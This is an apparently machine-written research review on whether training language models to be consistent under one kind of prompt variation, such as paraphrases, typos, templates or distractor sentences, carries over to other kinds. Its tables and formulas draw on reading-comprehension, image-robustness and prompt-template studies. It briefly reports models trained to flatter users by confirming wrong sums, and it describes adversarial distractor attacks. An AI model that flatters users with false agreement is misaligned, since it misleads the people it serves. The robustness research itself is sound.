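# Does training a language model to ignore one kind of prompt variation make it ignore others?

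## What it means for trained consistency to carry over to new kinds of prompt variation

A large language model computes its response from the exact characters of the text it receives, called the prompt, so two prompts that ask for the same thing can lead to different answers. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. Developers can reduce it by training the model further on examples in which the prompt varies but the right answer stays the same. This training covers only a limited set of variations, and users will come up with others. Does a model that has learned to ignore one kind of variation also ignore the others, or does each kind need its own training?

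One exam question is enough to show what the variations look like.

| Edit | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? A) Oxygen B) Carbon dioxide C) Nitrogen D) Hydrogen |
| Synonym | Which gas do plants *absorb* for photosynthesis? (same options) |
| Typo | Which gas do *plnats* take in for photosynthesis? (same options) |
| Template | *Below is a multiple-choice question. Reply with one letter. Question:* (same question) *Choices:* (same options) |
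| Option order | (same question) A) Carbon dioxide B) Hydrogen C) Oxygen D) Nitrogen |
| Added hint | (same question and options) *I think it's nitrogen, but I'm not sure.* |

Carbon dioxide is the right answer in every row. In the option-order row its letter moves from B to A, so a consistent model should switch letters to keep choosing the same gas.

A prompt perturbation is a change to a prompt that should not change the correct answer. Perturbations that come from the same kind of edit form a perturbation family. For example, all typos form one family, and all reorderings of the answer options form another. Changes of template, the fixed text into which a question is inserted, are a third. A model is invariant to a family when it gives the same answer to every variant of a prompt or, under a stricter definition, when it assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers. The stricter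 definition is useful because a model can keep choosing the same answer while its probability for that answer falls from 95% to 55%, and the next small edit may then change the answer.

Some published robustness tests don't meet this definition. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested open models on a range of edits, one of which replaced the correct option with "None of these". That edit changes which option is correct, so a model should switch its answer, and the resulting scores don't measure invariance.

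### Losses differ from one family to the next

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four families of edits to six multiple-choice exams and recorded how far each model's accuracy fell. Word-level edits include typos, split or merged words, dropped function words and stray spaces. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrasing rewords the question. To check that the riskiest word-level edits did not change the right answer, the researchers had a language model judge 2,400 edited questions. It found five in which the edit had damaged something the question needed, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators 94% of the time. The figures below are the percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful edit in each family, compared with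 the unedited exams.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Models differ in which kinds of prompt variation affect them most. Padding barely affects GPT-5, but paraphrasing lowers its score by more than five points. Llama 3.1 8B loses nothing when prompts are paraphrased, but padding cuts its 43% baseline score by about half.

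Each of these numbers is a worst case, and the word-level family had more chances to produce a large loss because it contains six edits and the others contain three. Edits within a family can also have very different effects. For Claude Opus 4.5, random runs of extra spaces lowered the score by 6.49 points and spaces around punctuation lowered it by 0.19, though both count as word-level. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six exams, their interval for GPT-5's loss from padding ran from 0 to 10.91 points. The two commercial models date from 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

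Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from synonyms in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, which tested 23 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic subjects. Synonym swaps lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, and changes to sentence structure lowered them by 1.64. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points to the synonyms, whereas in *Brittlebench* it lost 0.83 points across the six exams to a synonym-style rewording. The difference is most likely due to which words were replaced. Kostić and colleagues rewrote whole items, including the answer options. In their own sample question, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", even though they had told the rewriting model to keep technical terms. That option could also confuse a student who knew the theory, so the 7.72-point average probably overstates the effect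 of a harmless synonym.

Neither study reordered the options. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, tests a similar change. The model answers with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag", and the test swaps the two letters. On a set of ethics items, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of the acceptable cases and missed 6% of the objectionable ones. Rewording the policy left these rates almost unchanged, at 30% and 6%. Swapping the letters cut wrongful flags to 4% but raised misses to 46%.

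So steadiness under one edit is poor evidence of steadiness under another, at least in models without special training. It doesn't follow that training on one family would fail to help with the rest, because sensitivities of very different sizes can still have a common cause. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a candidate. Inside a model, each prompt produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the later layers compute the answer. If an edit moves this state by Δ**h**, then to a first approximation

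$$\Delta \log p(\text{correct answer}) \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{h},$$

where **g** is the gradient, which records how strongly the answer depends on each coordinate of the state. In the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden state furthest, slips of spacing and capitalisation moved it less, and paraphrases least. When Liu and Chu forced the movement to zero at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell. Their models are small and the approximation is crude for large movements, as they acknowledge. But the formula separates how far an edit moves the state from the direction in which it moves it, and direction turns out to matter a great deal for transfer.

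### Three ways to train for invariance

Consistency training rewards a model for producing the same output or the same internal state on a prompt and its variants. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its general objective as an expected distance:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\,\big]$$

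Here *x* is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two edits drawn from a pool, and *f* is whatever is being compared in the model with parameters θ, such as its answer probabilities or its hidden state. The function *d* measures how far apart the results are for the two edited versions of the question. The loss averages this distance over many questions and pairs of edits, and training adjusts θ to reduce it. Because the average includes only edits in the pool, the loss does not directly constrain how the model behaves under any other edit.

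*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three classes. The simplest mixes prompt variants into the training data. A developer writes or generates several versions of each training question, pairs each with the correct answer and trains as usual. The loss has no distance term, so the model becomes invariant indirectly, by learning to answer every version correctly and therefore alike. The developer can put all versions of a question in one training batch or train on one template at a time.

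A developer can also penalise differences between outputs. PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) adds to the ordinary loss a term based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions *p* and *q* through their midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$JS(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to "yes" and "no" for one version of a question, and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The midpoint of these distributions is 0.7 and 0.3. Their average KL divergence from the midpoint, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap). When this divergence is a term in the training loss, its weight sets how much consistency counts relative to getting the answer right.

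Bias-augmented consistency training, another method that works on outputs, needs no answer key. The developer records the model's answer to a clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue. Both methods assume that the variants share one correct output. This assumption fails when answer options are reordered, because the correct letter changes. A penalty that compared letters would push the model towards mistakes unless the developer first matched each letter to its option. Templates can also call for differently worded answers, so Sadrieh applies the penalty only among templates with the same expected response.

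The remaining class of methods trains the model's internal states. In activation consistency training, the developer records the model's hidden states at every layer on the clean prompt, then uses them as a fixed target and trains the model to produce similar states on the altered prompt. Contrastive methods such as CoIN train the model to have similar states for two versions of one question and dissimilar states for different questions. Without the second requirement, a model could minimize the loss by giving every prompt the same state, which would make it useless because it could not distinguish one question from another.

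### A scale of transfer

Trained consistency can generalise in several senses, and experiments on consistency training often differ mainly in which sense they test. For example, a developer might train a model on biology questions, each in five paraphrases.

The test closest to training uses new biology questions reworded by the same five recipes. Success shows that the model hasn't merely memorised the answers to its training questions, but it could still have learned to ignore only those five kinds of rewording.

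The next case is a held-out wording, a variant that training left out, from a family that it included, such as a sixth paraphrase in a different style when the model was trained on five. A model that stays consistent here has learned something about paraphrase beyond the strings it saw. But it may have learned only that words of similar meaning are interchangeable, which doesn't help with a misspelt word or a shuffled list of options.

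A held-out family is a kind of prompt variation that was entirely absent from training, as when a developer trains on paraphrases and tests on typos. If the model passes the test, a plausible explanation is that it learned a general habit, such as identifying the question and ignoring everything else. But it may have improved at biology generally, which would also make its answers steadier, or the families may overlap. Researchers draw the boundaries between families differently. Romanou and colleagues group extra spaces inside the question with typos and put extra spaces at its ends in a separate padding family. Liu and Chu group stray spaces with flipped capitals and stray punctuation, and treat typos separately. The same experiment could therefore count as held-out-family transfer under one scheme and as held-out wording under the other. The result is most convincing when the training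 and test edits change different parts of the prompt in different ways.

The furthest kind of carry-over is to a held-out family of variation on a new task, for instance to typos in a programming exercise after training on paraphrased biology questions. Romanou and colleagues found a good reason to treat this as a separate step. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, a far larger drop than on the multiple-choice exams. The models copied the broken words into their code, so a variable called "number" came out with a space in the middle and the program wouldn't run. Multiple-choice training doesn't require a model to repair a word before reusing it. If a model trained on biology paraphrases also coped with typos in programming problems, that would be strong evidence of a general ability to ignore irrelevant changes.

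A model that passes on held-out wordings but fails on held-out families of prompt variation has learned to ignore each family separately. If it already fails on held-out wordings, the leading explanation is that it memorised particular variants.

### Measuring consistency

Agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen variants of the same question receive the same answer. Suppose a model sees one question in ten templates and answers B under seven of them and C under three. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different templates. Both answers are B in 7 × 6 = 42 of them and C in 3 × 2 = 6, so agreement is 48/90, or about 0.53. This is close to the minimum for two answers, since even a five-to-five split gives 40/90, or about 0.44. Agreement can be much lower when a model's answers are spread over four options, so it is risky to compare the figure across tasks with different numbers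 of options.

The best-to-worst gap is the difference in score between the template on which a model does best and the one on which it does worst. It's easy to interpret, but it tends to grow as one adds templates, since a larger collection is more likely to include an extreme one. It can also miss instability. With two questions and two templates, for example, a model might get only the first question right under one template and only the second right under the other. Both templates score 50%, so the gap is zero, although the model changed its answer to every question. Sadrieh detects this instability by computing the gap for each question before averaging, which gives 100 points in this example. In his experiments, an average of 54% of the variability on individual questions came from particular pairings of template and question, which a ranking of templates would not reveal.

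Researchers measure the effect of added hints with the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt hints at it than when it doesn't. If a model picks "nitrogen" on 12 out of 100 questions without a hint and on 40 with one, the rate is 28 percentage points. Researchers subtract the 12 because the model makes those mistakes without the hint.

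A rise in any of these scores after training is weak evidence of carry-over without a fine-tuning control, meaning a model given the same amount of further training without the variants. Almost any training that makes a model better at a task also makes its answers agree more, because a model that is nearly always right rarely contradicts itself. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement under typos is 0.60 before training, 0.75 after paraphrase training, and 0.72 in a control trained on the unaltered questions. The paraphrases then account for only 0.03 of the 0.15 gain. Sadrieh's single-template baseline is close to such a control. It uses the same underlying questions as the multi-template runs, each in one format, but it therefore has fewer training instances, so a difference between the two could come from the amount of training data as well as its variety.

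Accuracy also needs checking, because a model that answers "carbon dioxide" to every question is perfectly consistent under rewording. Sadrieh points out that questions a model gets wrong under every template contribute zero variance, which makes a weak model look stable. He therefore also reports variance on "solvable" questions alone, those the model gets right under at least one template. This fixes the main distortion but introduces a smaller one, because each model is then measured on its own set of questions.

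The risk of reinforcing errors is greatest for methods that use the model's own answers as targets, because they train the model to repeat a wrong answer to the clean prompt on every variant. Africa and Mani write that "consistency is not the same as correctness". They applied seven consistency methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In the models that tended to confirm users' wrong sums, each method worsened this tendency more often than it reduced it.

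### An illustration in two dimensions

A numerical example, made up for this report and not based on a real model, shows how training a model to ignore one family of prompt variations can help, do nothing or do harm on other families.

Suppose a model's internal state is a point in a plane, and its answer depends on a score, the dot product of that point with a readout vector **w** = (1, 1). An edit to the prompt shifts the point by some vector **δ** and changes the score by **w** · **δ**, which has the same form as Liu and Chu's approximation. The absolute value of this change is the model's sensitivity to the edit. If paraphrases shift the point along **u** = (1, 0), the sensitivity to them is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.

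Training now makes the score invariant to paraphrase with the smallest possible change to **w**, which is to subtract the part that points along **u**. This projection leaves (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Since (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0, paraphrases no longer change the score. The effects of three edits not used in training are as follows.

| Shift caused by the edit | Sensitivity before, with **w** = (1, 1) | Sensitivity after, with (0, 1) | Transfer |
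|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.6 | partial |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | absent |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 0 | 0.7 | negative |

The shift (0.8, 0.6) lies mostly in the paraphrase direction, and projection removes the 0.8 and leaves the 0.6. The shift (0, 1) has no paraphrase component, so training doesn't change its effect. In the last row, (0.7, −0.7) did no harm before training because its two effects on the score, +0.7 and −0.7, cancelled. Projection removes the first effect and leaves the second, so the score now shifts by −0.7. Negative transfer, where training on one family of prompt variations makes behaviour on another worse, can therefore happen just because the untrained model's consistency depended on two effects cancelling.

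Training could instead leave the readout at (1, 1) and set the first coordinate of the internal state to zero, which would give the same numbers in the table. Either way, the model loses any useful information that coordinate held. For example, two questions with states (2, 0) and (0, 0) scored 2 and 0 before training but both score 0 afterwards, so the model can no longer tell them apart. This loss would show up in an accuracy check but not in a consistency score.

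A real model has thousands of dimensions, its layers aren't linear, and training changes states and readout together, so the example doesn't show which of the three outcomes is common. Training also determines the readout less than the example suggests. In a plane, invariance to (1, 0) leaves only one direction for the readout. In three dimensions, with paraphrases along (1, 0, 0), any readout of the form (0, *b*, *c*) satisfies the training equally well, but these readouts respond differently to every shift outside the trained direction. Which of them a model ends up with depends on where it started and how training changes it. For answer formats, there is a proof that the training data can't determine what a model does on formats it hasn't seen.

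## Early experiments in reading comprehension and image recognition

In theory, training data can fail to determine how a model behaves on unseen inputs. Most of the evidence that models often behave badly in such cases comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2019, on systems that answered questions about a paragraph or named the object in a picture. Researchers trained these systems to withstand one kind of disturbance, then changed the disturbance and found that most of the protection disappeared.

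### A distracting sentence, and the same trick moved

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models on SQuAD, a set of about 108,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a run of words in its paragraph. The F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100. Their AddSent test ends the paragraph with an extra sentence that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one.

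A program builds the sentence from the question. Given "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it swaps "ABC" for "NBC" and "domestic" for "foreign". It then takes a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and applies grammar rules to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that actually answers the question. AddSent uses the remaining version that hurts the model's performance most.

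Sixteen published models averaged 75.4 on the ordinary paragraphs and 36.4 with the extra sentence. People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because AddSent keeps the worst result from several versions, which gives a person several chances to make a mistake. They scored 89.2 when a single added sentence was chosen at random.

Jia and Liang then tried to remove this weakness through training. They generated a distracting sentence for every training question, skipping the crowdworkers to save money, and trained BiDAF, one of the sixteen models, from scratch on both the original and altered paragraphs. As a control, they trained a second BiDAF on the original paragraphs alone. They tested both on AddSent and on a modified version that put the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers. For example, AddSent always used "Jeff Dean" as the fake person,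 and the modified version used "Charles Babbage".

| Test paragraphs | F1, trained on original paragraphs | F1, trained on distractors as well |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the score by 35.6 points on the familiar version of the test but by only 4.9 on the modified one. The control did equally badly on both, so the modified test wasn't harder in itself. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. The training transferred poorly even though the modified sentences were generated by the same method. Because the modified test changed both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, it can't show which of them the model had relied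 on.

### What varied distractors taught

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested the two changes separately, using a stronger model built on pretrained word representations. They also tested a remedy called AddSentDiverse, a training method that inserts the distractor at a random place and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the same type, so that a model can't identify the distractor by its position or wording. Paragraphs with distractors made up a fifth of the data in both kinds of retraining.

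| Training data (F1 scores) | Unaltered | Distractor at end | At start | At random place | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the score of the model trained on AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.1, so position was the main cue. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scored about the same wherever the distractor appeared.

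The last row shows that training on a wider range of distractors protects a model over a wider range, not that it makes the model robust in general. AddSentDiverse already puts distractors at the start, at the end and everywhere between, so the test sentences fell inside the range of the training sentences. Both sets also came from the same rules for altering a question.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about carry-over. Wang and Bansal trained four copies of the model that differed only in where the training distractors went. The copy that always saw them first scored 79.81 with a distractor at the start and 60.22 with one at the end. The copy that always saw them last scored 79.54 at the end and 51.96 at the start. The copy that always saw them in the middle had trained on neither position, but it scored 74.33 at the start and 74.74 at the end. Skipping the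 middle would have been a poor rule, because paragraphs vary in length and real answers often appear there, so this copy probably had to use something about the distractor sentence itself.

### Distractors since 2018

Later work on distractors has mostly tested whether they still mislead models, and less often whether training against one kind of distractor helps with others. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned models on a small number of examples from difficult test sets, including Jia and Liang's. Some sets stopped being difficult, while others stayed hard. Quick improvement can mean that the original training data had a gap, but Jia and Liang's result suggests it can also mean that the model has found a cue that identifies the test examples. Only a modified test can separate these explanations.

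In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a small pretrained model. It gave exactly the right answer 85.46% of the time on ordinary SQuAD and 68.90% on AddSent. After training on a mixture that was one-fifth AddSent, it reached 88.43% on AddSent. But the distractor was always the last sentence, so a model that had only learned to skip that sentence could have gotten the same score.

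*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tested transfer more directly by training BERT, an early pretrained language model, against tiny numerical disturbances calculated to increase its error. BERT's AddSent score rose, mainly because the training improved its general performance. The researchers found little extra protection against AddSent's distracting sentences.

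Much larger models still follow distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 sets of tasks with added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text written to look relevant. The misleading text lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, from 77.8 to 48.0. Lee, Jo and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on data with the same three kinds of noise. The averages below are for that model.

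| Training | Random documents | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 24.6 |
| Imitating correct answers | 21.2 | 16.7 |
| Rewarding correct answers | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| Rewarding correct answers and use of the helpful information | 55.5 | 33.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B worse even on the kinds of noise it had trained on. Lee and colleagues often saw such training erase abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This differs from memorising a distractor's telltale features, which would have raised these scores. Rewarding the model for finding the useful material helped a great deal when the noise was random documents, but added only two points when it was misleading text. These experiments don't test transfer to a new kind of noise, because training and testing used the same three kinds.

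Developers have learned to vary the distractors in training data. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), each training prompt contains a marked block that names the one instruction the model should carry out. One to three decoy instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data surround that instruction, and the target output stays the same whichever distractors are added. A model that chooses an instruction by its position or commanding language makes errors, which the training loss penalises.

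### Images with one kind of distortion, and others

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found an even sharper failure to generalise in image recognition. Their networks sorted photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. The researchers trained a separate copy of one network, ResNet-50, from scratch on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast and noise. Each copy far outperformed human observers on its own distortion. On the other distortions, the copies did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs in a few cases and worse in some.

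Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions didn't solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one type of noise. These networks did well on all eight but recognised only 11 to 14% of images with the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

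In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image-recognition networks against each of 32 attacks and tested every network against all 32. The attacks were adversarial, meaning that an algorithm searched, within a size limit, for the change to an image that would best push the network towards a wrong answer. There were five types of attack, with six or seven sizes of each. Three types limited the change to pixel values in different ways. L∞ caps the change to any one pixel, L1 caps the total of all the changes, and L2 caps the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. The fourth type altered the image through JPEG compression, and the fifth, called elastic, warped it by moving its pixels.

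Training on strong elastic warping raised accuracy against strong warping but lowered it against all four other types, an example of negative transfer. Training against L2 carried over better. Those networks did slightly worse on L∞ than networks trained against L∞, but better on everything else. Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of attack sizes can distort the results, because a weak attack of one type makes robustness to it look easy. They therefore drew only conclusions that held across the whole range of sizes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a follow-up from the same line of work, introduces a benchmark of six test attacks that researchers are asked not to train on, so that a good score reflects robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

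A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training on noise did improve accuracy on other kinds of image corruption. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, they took a ResNet-50 that already recognised clean photographs and trained it further, adding random noise to half of each batch of images. They tested it on ImageNet-C, which has 15 corruptions covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

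The gain of roughly five points on the other families of corruption is much smaller than the gain on noise itself. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, so the published averages imply that accuracy on noise rose by about 32 points, from about 27% to about 59%.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2018 result to noise severity, since the earlier networks trained on far stronger noise. The noise level did strongly affect results in their own experiments. But the set-ups also differ in other ways. The 2018 networks started from scratch, and they failed worst when the unseen distortion was another kind of noise, whereas Rusak and colleagues measured how well noise training carried over to blur, weather and digital effects.

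Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that the similarity between altered training images and corrupted test images strongly predicted performance. Several recent training methods did markedly worse on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, a popular benchmark. What looks like general robustness on ImageNet-C may therefore come partly from training images that happen to resemble its test images.

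### Shortcuts, and what pretraining changes

The standard explanation for these failures is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Training changes a model only while the model still makes errors. If a model can remove most of its errors by learning never to answer from the last sentence, further training does little to teach it the harder skill of checking whether that sentence is about ABC or NBC.

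Wang and Bansal's results support this account directly, because the weakness mostly disappeared once the training data no longer contained the cue. The 2018 image experiments provide weaker evidence. They showed that robustness to one type of noise did not carry over to another, but they did not show which features the networks had used.

The BiDAF models and the 2018 image networks learned their task from scratch on a single dataset, whereas a pretrained language model has already processed misspelt forum posts, quizzes in many layouts and web pages full of irrelevant text before anyone trains it for consistency. Working out which words the writer meant helps it predict the next word in a badly typed post. Consistency training might therefore only need to strengthen an ability the model already has, which could help with several families of variation at once.

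*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a model can have such an ability and fail to use it. The researchers inserted a sentence suggesting a particular wrong option into medical exam questions. The models' hidden states showed that this sentence fitted the case worst, even when the models followed it. Blocking such sentences when they were detected from the hidden states raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points. The blocking happened while the models were answering, so the study leaves open whether training would teach a model to use the same signal against other disturbances.

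Pretraining also makes transfer harder to measure. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections taken from the web already contain blur, noise and compression, so a model trained on them may already have been trained on the test distortions. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as replacing each small tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers, which suggests that broad training gives some general robustness. That robustness was far from complete, since one large model scored 24.6% on images covered with stray image patches and 67.4% after training on that distortion.

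Typos raise the same difficulty for language models. Even if a developer leaves them out of consistency training, the model has already been trained on web text that contains them. A model that handles typos well after training on paraphrases may have handled them well before, so the experiment needs a fine-tuning control with the same pretraining.

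## Training on some prompt templates and testing on others

The easiest test of carry-over is to train a pretrained language model on some templates for a task, then test it on other templates, or wordings held out of training, for the same task. A model that failed this test would probably not cope with typos or reordered options after the same training. Two studies ran the test with many templates, and in both, training mostly helped on templates the model hadn't seen. It is harder to tell how much of that help came from the variety of templates and how much from learning the task.

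### A vote among templates

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, train a model to answer consistently across prompt templates without giving it the correct answers. Earlier work had found that a majority vote across templates gave the best overall accuracy on eleven classification tasks, so the method uses the model's most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer.

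RTE, one of their datasets, asks whether a statement follows from a passage, and it has ten templates. Suppose the passage is "Maria sold her car on Tuesday and now cycles to work" and the statement is "Maria no longer owns the car." One template might ask "Does it follow that…? Yes or no?" and another might ask whether the statement is true or false. For each template *v* and label *c*, the method computes the average log-probability per token of the words that express that label:

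$$s(v,c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}_v,\, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of the label's wording under that template. Averaging keeps a long label from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. The label with the highest score is that template's vote. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" is the template's margin, and a larger margin means a more confident vote. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

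| Templates | Vote | Margin for "yes" | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | 2.6, 2.1, 1.7 | −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 |
| 4 to 7 | yes | 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.7, −0.9, −1.0, −1.2 |
| 8 to 10 | no | −0.4, −0.9, −1.3 | −1.8, −2.0, −2.2 |

The model answers "yes" with seven of the ten templates, a strict majority, so "yes" becomes the pseudo-label. If the answers were split five to five, the method would skip the question.

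Training then raises the probability of "yes" under all ten templates, in whatever words each template uses for it. This part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the same loss a developer would use with a real answer key.

The remaining part of the loss pulls hesitant and dissenting templates towards confident ones. The method ranks the seven "yes" voters by margin and keeps the top few, with a limit of three for RTE. Templates 1 to 3 form this confident group. The other seven, including the four that voted "yes" with less confidence, each incur a penalty equal to the KL divergence between their output distribution and the confident group's average. The weight of the penalty is

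$$w = f_{\min} + (f_{\max} - f_{\min})\,\sigma(\Delta/\tau),$$

where Δ is the difference between the two groups' average scores for "yes" and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example Δ is −0.3 − (−1.4) = 1.1. The RTE settings are *f*<sub>min</sub> = 0.05, *f*<sub>max</sub> = 0.35 and τ = 2.2, so σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and *w* ≈ 0.24. The further the other templates lag behind, the harder the pull. A Jensen–Shannon penalty also keeps the three confident templates close to one another. If all ten templates had voted "yes" with a median margin of at least 1.4, the method would have applied that penalty to all ten and dropped the pull.

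### What the vote adds

The method's main baseline is swarm distillation, which Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, introduced. It draws pairs of templates and trains the output under each to match the output under the other, with no vote. Hejabi and colleagues prove that this amounts to pulling every template towards the plain average of all of them. If *q*₁ to *q*<sub>K</sub> are the output distributions under *K* templates, held fixed as targets, and *p* is the distribution being trained, then

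$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} KL(q_i\,\|\,p) = KL(\bar q\,\|\,p) + \text{constant},$$

where *q̄* is the average of the *q*<sub>i</sub>. With two labels, a margin of *m* gives "yes" a probability of σ(*m*). In the example the average over all ten templates is about 0.62, and over the confident three it is about 0.89. Swarm distillation would thus train the model towards a lukewarm "yes", because its target includes the templates that got confused.

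Zhou and colleagues reported that their method beat T0, then a leading model for tasks it hadn't been trained on, on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points of accuracy. The method helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct much less. Hejabi and colleagues used this small open model for most of their experiments and trained it on each of 11 classification datasets, with 4 to 15 templates per dataset. The table gives the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points, on the templates used in training.

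| Training | Mean F1 | Agreement | Spread of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.40 | −0.38 | −0.47 |
| Majority label only | +8.36 | +11.68 | −3.05 |
| Full Flip-Flop method | +8.94 | +11.62 | −3.29 |

For a given label on these tasks, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of that label that are right) with recall (the share of that label's cases that the model finds). This differs from the F1 used for SQuAD, which measures word overlap. The spread is a standard deviation.

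Nearly all of the benefit comes from the majority label. The pull towards confident templates adds about half a point of F1 and doesn't improve agreement. Training on the majority label alone mixes variants into the training data, with labels the model produced, and includes no consistency penalty. So this result can't show that penalising differences between templates is what makes a model steady. The full method also worked on a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with average gains of 7.98 points of F1 and 14.21 of agreement.

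The training labels come from the model's majority vote, so the gains depend on that vote being right. Hejabi and colleagues checked the untrained model's majority labels against the real answers.

| Dataset | F1 of majority labels | Model's F1, before and after | Agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 89.18 | 85.35 → 96.32 | 85.24 → 97.32 |
| RTE | 83.10 | 77.90 → 81.55 | 85.08 → 93.40 |
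| HellaSwag | 37.83 | 35.43 → 70.28 | 50.89 → 76.97 |
| WSC | 38.71 | 42.39 → 41.68 | 74.29 → 75.23 |
| CB | 35.82 | 31.70 → 31.81 | 46.73 → 50.26 |
| WiC | 1.20 | 11.45 → 9.99 | 85.00 → 87.01 |

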